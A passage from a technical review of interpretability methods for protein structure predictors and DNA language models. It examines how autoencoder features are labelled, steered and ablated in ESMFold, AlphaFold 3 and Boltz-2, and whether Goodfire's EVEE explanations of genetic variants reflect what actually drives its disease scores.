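Simon and Zou took a seven-letter sequence with a glycine in second place and a hidden amino acid in fifth place, and increased the activity of chosen features at the glycine only. Increasing three features that respond to glycine at every third position raised the model's predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position, three places along. In longer sequences with several hidden positions, the effect continued through further repeats and faded around the fifth. Three other features match glycine almost perfectly, two with an F1 of at least 0.99. Increasing their activity changed the prediction at the glycine itself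 but did not raise the probability of glycine at the hidden position.

The label "active on glycine" would be true of all six features, and it would have an excellent F1 score for the three that had no effect further along the chain. The experiment covered a few short, similar sequences, and Simon and Zou chose glycine because its effects are easy to measure. They consider steering more complex biological concepts an open problem.

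## Do the labelled parts cause the predictions, including predicted structures?

A correctly labelled feature need not contribute to a particular output, as Simon and Zou's glycine features showed. Later layers may not use it, or it may be active on the same proteins as another feature that does affect the output. The hypothetical zinc model could have one feature for the metal site and another for the protein family. Both would be active on nearly the same natural proteins, even if only the family feature raised the predicted probability of zinc binding.

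### Ablation, steering and their controls

If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ in an activation x, a researcher can ablate it by subtracting fᵢdᵢ, or steer it by adding a multiple α of dᵢ:

ablation: x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

steering: x′ = x + αdᵢ

The rest of the network then runs on x′, and the researcher compares the new output with the original. Both formulas keep the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors don't count as an effect of the feature.

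Almost any disturbance changes the output a little, so the effect of changing a labelled feature should be compared with the effect of changing random ones. Suppose that ablating the feature "cysteines that hold zinc" lowers the zinc model's probability from 0.95 to 0.60. If ablating random features lowers it to 0.62 on average, the labelled feature has hardly more effect than a random one. The random changes should also be as large as the real one. Ablating a feature with a strength of 5 takes ten times as much out of the activation as ablating one with a strength of 0.5, and this alone may explain its larger effect. If the label names a quantity that can go up or down, such as electric charge, steering in the opposite direction should have the opposite effect.

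The changed activations should also stay close to natural ones. If α is very large, x′ may be unlike any activation a real protein produces, and the later layers were not trained to handle such values. The output is then weak evidence of how the model processes real proteins.

If removing a feature doesn't change the prediction, that result is also ambiguous. The model may not use the feature, or other features may carry the same information.

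A feature can have a clear, specific effect on a prediction even if its label is wrong. If a feature labelled "cysteines that hold zinc" actually detects a protein family, ablating it will still lower the zinc model's probability. To find out which label is correct, a researcher also has to change the input, for example by building the metal site into an unrelated protein and checking whether the feature becomes active.

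### Steering a protein language model towards zinc fingers

Two groups have tried to make a small ESM-2 model produce zinc fingers by steering its internal parts. In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) chose autoencoder features by their overlap with database annotations, so no language model wrote the labels. They started from a random sequence, multiplied a feature's strength by one number and added another, and let the model choose a new amino acid at every position. They repeated this for 100 rounds and kept the sequence on which the feature had been strongest.

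The experiment produced 180 sequences, one for each combination of length and steering settings. A tool that searches for known zinc-finger patterns found 24 matches when two features were raised together, three when only one was raised, and none with random features or no steering. The random-feature control makes this fairly good evidence that the two features make the model more likely to generate zinc fingers.

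Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons labelled by GPT-4.1-nano. For each target property, a language model selected neurons with matching labels, and the researchers increased those neurons' activations. They steered towards high and low values of molecular weight, the GRAVY score for water-avoidance, and an instability index computed from the sequence. For each property, the "high" sequences shifted towards higher values than the "low" ones, while steering random neurons had no such effect. This supports the labels as a group, but it is weaker evidence for any single label because a few correct ones could have produced the whole effect.

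Negative steering gave inconsistent results. Multiplying the activations by a negative number should reverse the effect, and it did for the GRAVY score. But the instability index showed no clear change in either direction, and the sequences became heavier whether the neurons were labelled "high" or "low" molecular weight. The labels may be wrong, or the negative values may be too far outside the natural range for the model to process sensibly. The second explanation would also cast doubt on the results of positive steering, because Banerjee and colleagues multiplied activations by 10 in one model and by 200 in another.

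They also generated 100 sequences by raising neurons with "zinc finger" in their labels. Only one contained a fully correct version of the classic pattern of two cysteines separated by two to four letters, then twelve letters, then two histidines separated by three to five letters. Chance alone could produce one such sequence in 100. The pattern has four fixed letters and nine possible spacings, so if cysteine and histidine each make up a tenth of the letters, the probability that a match begins at a given position is about 9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0009. In a sequence with 50 possible starting positions, the probability of at least one match is more than 4 percent.

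Some of the sequences do seem to have been rich in these letters, since one near miss that Banerjee and colleagues report is "HCCCCACACF". The neurons might therefore promote cysteine and histidine without representing a zinc finger. Shuffling the letters of each sequence and searching again would show how many matches come from composition alone. The same check would be useful for the 24 matches of Villegas Garcia and Ansuini, although composition is a less likely explanation there because their sequences had at most 60 letters, which makes chance matches less likely.

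The generated proteins are also very unlike natural ones. Banerjee and colleagues estimate a folding energy of 172 kilocalories per mole for the one with the correct zinc finger. The typical range is 5 to 15, and they conclude that the protein probably could not fold.

### How a structure predictor works

ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence alone, has three parts. The sequence first goes through ESM2-3B, a protein language model with three billion parameters. A "folding trunk" of 48 blocks then updates two sets of vectors. The single representation has one vector of 1,024 numbers for each amino acid, and the pair representation has one vector of 128 numbers for each pair of amino acids. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the pair representation contains 90,000 vectors, or about 11.5 million numbers. In every block, each representation helps update the other. Finally,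 a structure module converts both into three-dimensional coordinates. ESMFold can feed the predicted structure back into the trunk and repeat the process, which is called recycling. It also outputs a confidence score, pLDDT, for each amino acid.

AlphaFold and the Boltz models normally also receive a table of the protein's evolutionary relatives, called a multiple sequence alignment. As *the illustrated alphafold* explains, each row is the corresponding protein from a different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to change together during evolution, so correlated columns suggest that the amino acids at those positions touch.

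AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 also produce coordinates differently from ESMFold. Their diffusion modules start with atoms in random positions and remove the randomness in many small steps, guided by the single and pair representations. According to *Analyzing AlphaFold 3's Diffusion Trajectory*, the structure takes its proper overall shape only in the last steps.

A researcher could attach an explanation to any of these stages. "This amino acid is a cysteine" would fit the language model or the single representation. "These two cysteines end up close together" describes a relation between two positions, so it fits more naturally with the pair representation.

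### From language-model features to a folded protein

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang tested how accurately ESMFold predicts structures when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the language model's activations. ESMFold normally uses all layers of ESM2-3B, so they first removed all but the last, layer 36. This did not reduce accuracy on their test proteins. The average distance between predicted and experimental atom positions was 2.9 ångströms, compared with 3.1 for the unmodified ESMFold. The distance was 3.2 ångströms when the reconstruction replaced layer 36's activations, and 15.1 with no language-model input.

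The reconstruction therefore preserved ESMFold's average accuracy almost completely, but it preserved individual structures less well. ESMFold's predictions from the reconstruction differed from its predictions from the original layer by 3.1 ångströms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. That average is about as large as the difference between the unmodified ESMFold's predictions and experiment. So for at least some proteins, the reconstruction led to a different structure that was about as accurate. An explanation of ESMFold has to account for the structure it predicts, so comparing the two sets of predictions matters more than comparing them with experiment. The test covered only 17 of 34 benchmark proteins, because Parsan and colleagues left out very long ones and those on which ESMFold was already badly wrong.

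They then steered one feature that correlated strongly with water-avoidance, a description they wrote themselves. Lowering the feature in myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, increased the surface area exposed to water by 31.5 percent. The predicted structure also became more exposed when ESMFold received the correct sequence and only the representation changed. The description implies this increase, since amino acids that mix well with water tend to sit on the outside of a protein.

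Three of four random features had no effect at the same steering strengths, and the fourth had a very small effect on the surface. When the chosen feature was steered the other way, the language model produced more water-avoiding sequences, as the description predicts, but the exposed surface did not shrink. It barely changed at moderate strengths and grew by 16 percent at the highest. A partly disrupted protein exposes more surface whatever the cause, so the increase in myoglobin's exposed surface may come partly from damage to the fold. The test, on a single protein, supports "water-avoidance" as a description of the feature's effect on sequences better than it supports a specific effect on structure.

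### Charge and distance in the folding trunk

The strongest causal evidence about folding comes from *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), which studies ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1. The paper examines when the trunk determines whether a stretch of protein becomes a pair of helices or a hairpin (two straight strands side by side, joined by a tight turn).

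Their main method was activation patching. They ran a protein with a hairpin through the model and saved its representations. They then ran a helical protein and, in the region of interest, replaced its representations with the saved ones. They also did the reverse, with a helical donor and a hairpin target. When they replaced both the single and the pair representation in all 48 blocks of the trunk, about 40 percent of roughly 10,000 attempts transferred the donor's shape.

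Lu and colleagues used these successful cases to find which blocks matter. Replacing the single representation in one block worked only in about the first eight blocks. Replacing the pair representation in one block of ESMFold or OpenFold worked from about block 25 onwards. When they cut the path from the single to the pair representation during the early blocks, the pair representation no longer came to resemble the donor's. So the early blocks normally copy information about the amino acids into the pair representation, and the later blocks turn it into geometry.

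Lu and colleagues tested electric charge in more detail. They averaged the single representations of positively charged amino acids and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones to get a "charge direction". Attraction between opposite charges often helps hold a natural hairpin together, so they pushed one helix towards positive charge and its neighbour towards negative charge. In all three models, some of the helices turned into hairpins. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms further apart. General damage to the hairpin could explain that separation, but it is a poor explanation for new hairpins forming.

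In the later blocks, a linear probe on the pair representation explained about 90 percent of the variance in the distance between two amino acids. Lu and colleagues also produced hairpins by moving the representations of selected pairs along the probe's direction, towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms, which is typical of neighbouring strands.

Lu and colleagues chose the words "charge" and "distance" before looking for the matching directions, then used interventions to test those words directly. Choosing the words first has an advantage over labelling features afterwards, because the meaning of each word determines the experiment. However, this method can only confirm concepts that somebody has already thought of, and here it covers two.

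Many of the changed states are also unnatural. The distance experiment moved representations by 20 standard deviations along the probe's direction. The resulting structures had low confidence scores, and some had clashing atoms or broken chains. A method that designs sequences for a given structure could not recover sequences that fold into these structures. Patching the trunk also produced hairpins more often than inserting the hairpin's sequence into the input did. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the trunk's representations carry information beyond the raw sequence. It also means that some patched states led to a hairpin where the corresponding real sequence would not have.

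They also used a linear map to translate pair representations from one model into another. Hairpins appeared in about 15 percent of cases when ESMFold received late-block representations from OpenFold and in 10 percent when it received them from Boltz-1, compared with 22 percent when it received ESMFold representations. Some descriptions of one model's trunk may therefore apply to the trunks of other models.

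### Testing machine-written labels in the trunk

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 8,567 autoencoder features in ESMFold's trunk, 5,595 from the single representation and 2,972 from the pair representation. For each single-representation feature, they gave the language model descriptions of the amino acids that activated it most, including their surroundings in the folded protein and any database annotations. For each pair feature, they gave it descriptions of the pairs of amino acids involved. The labels include "Long-range tertiary contact" and "Cysteine disulfide pairs" (a disulfide is a bond between two cysteines).

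They next estimated which features in one block drive which features in a later block. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the earlier block's features from zero to their actual strengths and adds up how much the later feature changes along the way because of each one. They checked these estimated links by ablating the earlier feature and measuring the later one, and they compared the result with two controls:

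| | Single representation | Pair representation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect relative to a change of the same size | 56.6 times | 31.7 times |
| Effect relative to a change of the same size and the same alignment with the later feature | 1.42 times | 1.64 times |
| Cases in which the effect exceeded the stricter control | 62 percent | 88 percent |

The first control is easy to beat because, in a space of many dimensions, a random change almost entirely misses the direction that the later feature depends on. The stricter control pushes equally far along that direction. Liu and colleagues rightly base their claim on the stricter control, which still supports the links but shows a much smaller advantage. Many ablation studies compare only with random features, and their effects might also shrink under a stricter control.

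Ablating any single feature measurably changed the model's predicted distances but left the predicted fold essentially unchanged. Many features contribute to the prediction, and the contribution of any one labelled feature is small. "Cysteine disulfide pairs" may be a correct label, but it can't by itself explain why ESMFold predicts a particular fold.

These ablations show that one feature influences another, but they don't test whether the labels are accurate, because the result would be the same if the labels were blank. To test the labels, Liu and colleagues grouped the pair features by label and trained a probe on each group. Features labelled as strand pairing predicted paired strands better than they predicted contacts within a helix, and features labelled as helical did the opposite. Both groups predicted better than random groups of the same size. This is good evidence that the labels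 correctly describe when the features are active, at least for these broad categories.

Liu and colleagues also compared the links with known biochemistry, which supports about 73 percent of them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this figure measures the links' plausibility, not whether they describe the model correctly. For example, Liu and colleagues reject a link from "Glycine and Histidine residues" to "Cysteine disulfide pairs" because a disulfide needs cysteine and neither amino acid supplies it. The objection is sound as chemistry, but the model may have learned that certain glycines and histidines tend to occur near disulfides, in which case the link would describe the model correctly.

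Liu and colleagues also checked whether amino-acid type explained a feature's score. The feature that best detected sites where sugars attach to a protein scored 0.950 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they compared only amino acids of the same type, the score fell to 0.563. In the kind of site they examined, the sugar attaches to an asparagine, and the feature mostly detected asparagine. Labelling it "sugar attachment site" would therefore have been misleading despite its excellent original score. Their method found a better feature when they selected for the stricter score.

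They found that a probe on ESM2-3B's last layer detected metal-binding amino acids with a score of 0.978, and adding features from the trunk raised it only to 0.992. For contacts between amino acids, the trunk's features raised the score from 0.636 to 0.954. A label such as "holds zinc" therefore mostly describes something the language model has represented before folding begins, but an explanation of how the chain brings the four zinc-holding amino acids together has to include the trunk.

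### Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3

Newer structure predictors have so far received fewer interventions on their internal parts. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, trained autoencoders on Boltz-2's representations of proteins bound to small molecules. A separate set of features for every pair would be unmanageable, so they gave each amino acid one set of features and used it to reconstruct both representations. The reconstruction for a pair is the sum of a contribution from the first member and a contribution from the second:

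ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + b

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the features of the two amino acids, R and C are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset.

This keeps the number of features small but limits what they can express. Suppose amino acid 1 touches 3 and 2 touches 4, but 1 does not touch 4 and 2 does not touch 3. In a sum of this form, the cells for the two touching pairs always add up to the same vector as the cells for the two pairs that don't touch, so no setting of the features can mark only the real contacts. Features like these can record that an amino acid has many contacts, but they are poorly suited to recording which amino acids it touches.

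Migliorini and colleagues compared database concepts with the features in two layers. About 29 percent of the concepts had a well-matching feature in the earlier layer, and 24 percent had one in the later layer. The matched concepts include disulfide bonds and the active sites of proteases (enzymes that cut proteins). The researchers took the labels from databases instead of having a language model write them.

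Migliorini and colleagues also used the features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a small molecule binds. On new complexes, 291 of the 16,384 features accounted for about 53 percent of the variance in those estimates. Most of the features with the greatest influence on this prediction were active on the small molecules, for which the databases had hardly any annotations, so these features have no labels. They did not ablate any features, and they leave steering and automated labelling to future work. They also ran Boltz-2 without evolutionary relatives, which substantially changes its binding estimates.

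*bish-bash-fold*, a 2026 machine-learning workshop paper, examines a later stage, the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. The researchers trained autoencoders on activations from the denoising steps, then removed parts of the input. They sorted features by whether the relatives switched them on or off, whether they depended on the protein's own sequence, or whether they stayed active regardless. The researchers chose the category names themselves, but the input changes support the names because each describes how a feature responds to such a change. The experiment does not show how the features affect the coordinates. Probes on the features predicted whether newly designed proteins would work in the laboratory, for example whether they would dissolve, better than the confidence score pLDDT did. The features therefore contain this information, but a probe can't show that the diffusion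 module uses it.

*AlphaInterp*, a 2026 preprint, probes AlphaFold 3's single and pair representations at four points between input and output. Its main conclusion, that AlphaFold 3 relies mostly on evolutionary relatives, rests on experiments that changed the input. Accuracy held up when the alignment of related sequences was heavily damaged but collapsed when there was no alignment, even for proteins in the training set. A few distant relatives restored most of the accuracy, many near-identical sequences did not, and unrelated sequences in the same format failed completely. The unrelated sequences are a good control because they show that AlphaFold 3 needs the alignment's content, not just its presence.

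The preprint sums this up by calling AlphaFold 3 "a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm", in which the relatives activate knowledge of folds stored in the model. This resembles the zinc model that recognises a family, except that AlphaFold 3 apparently can't recognise a fold from the protein's own sequence. The input experiments support the dependence on relatives. They are less direct evidence for stored folds, since a model that computed contacts afresh from the correlated changes would also need diverse relatives. The preprint also reports that changing the model's internal representations changes its predicted confidence. This intervention shows an effect on the model's estimate of its own accuracy, not on the predicted structure. The evidence that the same representations encode biophysical properties comes from probes.

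*Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions* introduces CAAT, a tool that uses AlphaFold's attention scores to find the positions in a protein that determine which of several shapes AlphaFold predicts. Changing these positions altered the prediction substantially. Changing positions that CAAT had ignored altered it less, regardless of what experiments show about the real protein. This is a good sign that CAAT explains the model, because a method that only reproduced known biology would fail wherever AlphaFold is wrong.

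CAAT outputs a list of positions. The researchers interpreted this list to mean that AlphaFold selects shapes through simple, sparse patterns of amino acids, and their mutations support that interpretation as far as the choice of positions is concerned. It is still unknown why AlphaFold prefers one shape. For XCL1, a protein that can switch between two folds, AlphaFold predicted the paired form too often, and a reviewer suggests in a published comment that the training data may contain more structures like that form.

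For complexes of several proteins, *Dissecting the Black Box of AlphaFold in Protein–Protein Complex Assembly* reports that AlphaFold relies mainly on the shapes of the individual proteins and on patterns at the surfaces where they meet. Correlated changes between the partner proteins matter little. This explanation is also in the researchers' wording.

### How much of the computation the features cover

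All these autoencoders lose part of the activations they describe, and each study covers only some layers:

| Study | Where the features come from | What the reconstruction preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Villegas Garcia and Ansuini | 1 of 6 layers of a small ESM-2 | Prediction loss for hidden amino acids rises by 0.10 |
| Parsan and colleagues | 2 of 36 layers of ESM2-3B | ESMFold's error is 3.2 ångströms instead of 2.9 (layer 36) |
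| Liu and colleagues | 5 of 48 blocks of ESMFold's trunk | 86 to 90 percent of the variance (single representation) |
| Migliorini and colleagues | 2 layers of Boltz-2 | No figure reported |

These measures are hard to compare, and some make a reconstruction seem more accurate than it is. A rise of 0.10 in prediction loss means that the model gives the correct amino acid about 10 percent less probability on average. Even before anyone writes a label, a reconstruction that preserves 87 percent of the variance has a typical error √0.13 ≈ 0.36 times as long as the activation, with both measured from the average activation.

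Allowing more active features reduces this loss. Liu and colleagues could preserve 97 to 99 percent of the variance with 128 active features per amino acid, but they used 16 to keep the features interpretable. For a protein of 300 amino acids, even 16 per amino acid come to 4,800 active features in one block. The same protein's pair representation has 90,000 cells, so 16 features per cell would add up to as many as 1.44 million. An explanation short enough to read would have to leave out nearly all of them.

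Another common figure is the share of a database's concepts that have matching features in the model. Parsan and colleagues found matches for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts in ESM2-3B, compared with at most 95 in a much smaller ESM-2. Most of a model's computation could remain undescribed even if it had a feature for every Swiss-Prot concept.

Liu and colleagues argue that five blocks are a sufficient sample of ESMFold's trunk because different blocks have similar representations, with a similarity of up to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 among the middle blocks. This is reasonable for listing what the trunk represents but less convincing for explaining how it computes, because each block adds a small update to what it receives. Two neighbouring blocks can have almost identical representations even when the update that separates them is what brings two strands together.

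## How are measurements of a model's internals turned into an explanation of one prediction?

A label describes what a feature responds to across many proteins, but a doctor with one patient wants an explanation of a single prediction. Several systems write such an explanation in two stages. They first take measurements of the model for that input, such as which known properties probes can find in its activations, or how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They then give these measurements to a language model, which writes them up as a paragraph.

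The main example is EVEE (Evo Variant Effect Explorer), which the interpretability company Goodfire built with the Mayo Clinic and presents in *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*. It covers the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database of changes in human DNA and their effects on health. ClinVar lists the effect of roughly 2 million of these variants as uncertain, so a doctor who finds one of these in a patient learns very little.

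### A score and a profile

EVEE runs Evo 2 on the DNA around a variant twice, once with the usual letter (the reference) and once with the changed one. At each position t, it subtracts one activation from the other:

Δₜ = zₜ(variant) − zₜ(reference)

A probe takes these differences and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the variant is to cause disease. Goodfire trained only the probe and left Evo 2 unchanged.

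Averaging the differences over positions would lose information, because an increase at one position can cancel a decrease at another. EVEE's probe instead records which changes occur together. *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation*, a study of melon variants that adapted the probe, gives the steps. Two learned matrices, A and B, each reduce a difference to a short list of patterns, and the probe combines their products across positions, in outline:

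C = mean over positions of (AΔₜ)(BΔₜ)ᵀ

Suppose two patterns both change by +2 at one position and by −2 at another. Each pattern's average change is zero, but the product of their changes averages 4, so C records that they changed together. The probe then compresses C and computes the score from it.

The entries of C have no names, so they can't supply the words for an explanation. For that, Goodfire trained other probes on reference DNA to predict properties that biologists have already annotated, such as whether a position belongs to a particular protein domain. If aₖ is the output of the probe for property k, the variant's effect on that property is

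pₖ = aₖ(variant) − aₖ(reference)

These numbers form the variant's disruption profile. The public dataset *EVEE* (Pearce and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,252,870 variants, each with a disease score and about 4,900 other probe outputs. EVEE's tool for language-model agents offers 325 annotations in 13 categories, according to *EVEE MCP Server*, Glama's listing of the tool's documentation.

A language model writes the explanation from the profile, the disease score and information about the gene. In Goodfire's example, the language model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores and profiles are already available for all 4.2 million variants, while EVEE generates the explanations on demand.

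### From profile to paragraph

A privately run wiki about the gene STRC records some of EVEE's output (STRC Wiki's *EVEE (Evo Variant Effect Explorer)*). One variant replaces a G with an A on chromosome 15 and creates a stop codon, which ends the protein early. ClinVar lists the variant as disease-causing, and EVEE scored it 100 percent.

In its profile, the splice-acceptor probe's output fell by 0.62. A splice acceptor marks the end of a stretch that cells cut out of a gene's RNA copy. EVEE's output also mentioned the loss of a polypyrimidine tract, a run of letters that normally precedes a splice acceptor, and DFNB16, an inherited form of deafness.

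According to the wiki, the model "clearly understands STRC biology". The disease name isn't evidence of this, because none of the 13 annotation categories covers diseases. The name probably came from the language model's background knowledge or from the gene information it was given. The invented statements below use these details to show how one paragraph can mix several kinds of claim.

| Statement in the paragraph | Likely origin | What would test it |
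|---|---|---|
| "The variant creates a stop codon." | The variant's database record | The genetic code |
| "The splice-acceptor signal falls by 0.62." | An annotation probe | The disruption profile |
| "The cell will splice the RNA incorrectly." | The language model's inference | An RNA measurement in a laboratory |
| "Harmful variants in this gene cause DFNB16." | Gene information or background knowledge | The medical literature |
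| "The score is high because the variant disrupts splicing." | No measurement | Restoring the splice signal and recomputing the score |

A reader would take the last statement as the explanation of the prediction. It may be true, but a stop codon is often enough to make a variant harmful, so the score might depend on the stop codon instead. The wiki also lists a variant two letters away that changes a single amino acid and scores only 20 percent. If the splice-acceptor probe fell by a similar amount for that variant, the fall alone could not explain the score of 100 percent.

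### How good are the measurements?

Goodfire measures the disease score's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful variant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. EVEE reached 0.997 on about 839,000 single-letter variants (*EVEE*'s abstract gives 833,000). It reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although the probe was not trained on them.

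These figures combine easy and hard cases, so they can overstate how well a probe does on the hard ones. Suppose half of the harmful variants create stop codons, no harmless ones do, and a probe always ranks the stop codons highest. If its AUROC on the other half is 0.94, its overall AUROC is (1 + 0.94) ÷ 2 = 0.97. Goodfire reports that EVEE also outperforms other tools within separate types of variant, which partly answers this concern.

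The evidence is less favourable for missense variants, which replace one amino acid with another. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, a write-up shared from the Goodfire account ching-goodfire and not peer-reviewed, describes a test on 9,841 missense variants in 60 genes. Each probe scored variants in genes it had not seen in training. AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor, reached an AUROC of 0.963 and outperformed every freshly trained probe, including those on Evo 2. The test was small and did not use EVEE's final probe, but it is a reason for caution about claims that EVEE is the best tool for every kind of variant.

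MAPS applies EVEE's design to proteins, using the largest ESMC model. The share of harmful variants differs greatly between genes, so a probe can score well by recognising the gene without learning anything about the mutation, a shortcut much like the zinc model's. MAPS therefore excludes from its test set any protein related to one in the training set. Its AUROC of 0.948 is good under this rule, but results vary greatly between proteins. Of the 161 proteins with enough test variants, 19 had an AUROC below 0.8.

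The annotation probes need the same scrutiny because the terms used in the text come from them. In ching-goodfire's *MAPS*, the probe for metal-binding amino acids has an AUROC of 0.833 but an average precision of only 0.22. These amino acids are rare, so even a probe that ranks them fairly well produces many false positives.

Some of these probes also detect something simpler than their names suggest. In an earlier version of MAPS, the active-site probe reached an AUROC of 0.945, but a classifier given only the identity of the amino acid reached 0.919. Active sites often contain histidine, cysteine or aspartate, so replacing one of these can lower the probe's output even where no active site exists. A language model that describes its input accurately would then report a damaged active site.

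Goodfire trained EVEE's annotation probes on reference DNA, so high accuracy on natural splice sites would not by itself show that the probes can detect when a single-letter change breaks a site. Testing this requires variants with laboratory-measured effects on splicing.

### Does the disease score depend on the profile?

EVEE computes its disease score without using the outputs of its annotation probes. Goodfire describes the score probe's input as the differences between activations, and the melon study built its version the same way. In the published version of MAPS, the annotation and score probes take their input from different layers of the protein model.

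The profile describes what the activations contain, but the score may not depend on it. Suppose Evo 2's activations record both how well a splice site works and how strongly evolution has conserved that stretch of DNA, but the score probe uses only conservation. Real splice sites are usually conserved, so a variant that breaks one will typically get a high score and also cause a large fall in the splice probe's output. The language model will write that the variant is harmful because it disrupts splicing. A geneticist would agree, and might be right about the patient, but the score would have been the same if the splice site had been intact.

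The error would matter for a variant that breaks a splice site in poorly conserved DNA. EVEE would give the variant a low score, and a doctor who had read the earlier explanations would wrongly take that score as evidence that splicing was unaffected.

The score probe plausibly learned to use evidence of a broken splice site, particularly for variants inside splice sites, because it receives the whole difference, including whatever the splice probe detects, and a broken splice site is a very strong sign of disease. But this is an expectation about what the probe learned, and judging by the available numbers from MAPS, a score can depend mostly on things the profile doesn't name.

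In that test, ching-goodfire tried to separate harmful from harmless missense variants using only the profile. The ten most informative properties gave an AUROC of 0.645, and all 18 gave 0.669. For comparison, one can ask a protein language model how probable it finds the new amino acid relative to the original:

log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

This single number gave 0.873 with no training on disease labels, and adding the whole profile raised that only to 0.879. The tested profile left out conservation and fold stability, which ching-goodfire considers the main differences between harmful and harmless missense variants.

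These results came from an older protein model and a short list of properties, so EVEE's longer list could do considerably better, especially for variants that affect splicing. The test also measured only whether the profile predicts disease. A more direct test would measure the explanation's coverage, which is how much of the variation in EVEE's own scores the profile can reproduce.

A large disruption doesn't necessarily mean a high score. MAPS scored the harmful variant T48K in the gene GNAI1 at 0.9999, and properties related to how tightly the protein packs around the site changed by 6 to 8 standard deviations. It scored the harmless variant A467S in GNAS at 0.0002, yet conservation and predicted confidence still changed by about 5 standard deviations. A language model that received only the largest changes could make either variant sound harmful.

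EVEE's public tool selects disruptions this way. The code in Glama's *get_variant_disruptions* calculates the difference between the variant and the reference for every annotation, sorts the differences by size without using the disease score, and returns the top 15 by default. Even so, the documentation recommends the tool for understanding "WHY a variant is predicted pathogenic or benign". It would be more accurate to recommend it for finding which annotated properties change most in Evo 2's activations.

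### Connecting the text to the score

One repair is to change the activations and recompute the score. If an annotation probe is linear, as most of those in MAPS essentially are, its weights form a direction wₖ, and a researcher can undo the variant's effect on property k at each position:

zₜ′ = zₜ(variant) − (wₖ·Δₜ ÷ |wₖ|²) wₖ

The probe then gives the same output as for the reference, while every part of the activation at right angles to wₖ is unchanged. If the disease score falls from 0.99 to 0.50, and equally large changes in comparable directions hardly affect it, the score depends on something in the splice direction. EVEE could rank disruptions by this effect on the score instead of by their size, and the language model would then have a measurement to support its claims about what caused the score.

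The direction could still reflect conservation as well as splicing, since a probe uses any information that helps it predict. Changing the DNA can help separate the two. For the STRC variant, a researcher could look for one change that creates a stop codon but leaves the splice acceptor intact, and another that breaks the splice acceptor without creating a stop codon, then compare the scores of all three variants.

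Another repair is to calculate the score from named properties in the first place. Switzerland Omics (2026) describes a variant score called AVI that uses 16 biological features. In outline,

score = w(x)·x + v·x + b + o

where x lists the 16 feature values, v holds weights that are the same for every variant, w(x) holds extra weights calculated for this particular variant, b is a constant, and o is a small adjustment for insertions and deletions. Each feature's contribution is its value times its two weights added together. The contributions account for the whole score apart from b and o, so a language model that narrates them is describing the score's actual calculation.

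But the contributions don't directly show what would happen if a feature changed, because the extra weights depend on the features. Suppose splicing and conservation both have the value 1 and a fixed weight of 1, and splicing gets an extra weight of twice the conservation value. Splicing then contributes 3 and conservation contributes 1, for a total of 4. If conservation drops to 0, the total falls by 3, even though conservation contributed only 1. A sentence such as "splicing accounts for most of the score" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to a feature's contribution or to the effect of changing that feature.

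The AVI design may also reduce accuracy when the named features leave out something important, as the low AUROC of the MAPS profile suggests. If another neural network supplies the feature values, the explanation doesn't cover how that network calculated them.

### Narrating the contributions of the input

Other systems measure how much each input contributed to the output and have a language model describe those contributions in words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tests this on a model that predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The model uses six kinds of data: demographics, cognitive tests, genotype, brain MRI, amyloid PET scans (which show protein deposits in the brain) and markers in spinal fluid.

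Kamalov calculated each input's contribution as its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.30 without PET or MRI, 0.50 with PET alone, 0.40 with MRI alone and 0.70 with both. PET adds 0.20 when it comes before MRI (0.50 − 0.30) and 0.30 when it comes after (0.70 − 0.40), so its contribution is 0.25. MRI adds 0.10 when it comes before PET and 0.20 when it comes after, so its contribution is 0.15. The two contributions sum to 0.40, the full increase from 0.30 to 0.70.

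The contributions come from the prediction model's own outputs, so they don't have EVEE's gap between profile and score. They show how the output depends on the inputs but don't describe the steps in between.

In chemistry, Wellawatte and Schwaller's XpertAI framework likewise has a language model write up feature contributions, with help from the scientific literature. XpertAI trains a substitute tree-based model on the user's dataset and calculates the contributions from that model. The text can suggest how molecular structure relates to a property, but it doesn't explain a separately trained neural network that predicts the same property.

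A substitute model can make almost all the same predictions as the original and still compute them differently. If a decision tree used the metal site while the zinc model used the protein family, a language model that described the tree would give the wrong reason for the zinc model's prediction. Training the tree on the zinc model's outputs instead of laboratory results would help, provided the training proteins include mutants and unrelated zinc binders.

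Kamalov's study addresses missing data. PET scans are expensive and many patients decline a spinal tap, so the prediction model often uses a substitute value, such as the average of other patients. Shapley values can credit this substitute as if it were a real result. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures it as the share of the total contribution assigned to missing tests. If the PET result in the example above were a substitute, the share would be 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or about 63 percent.

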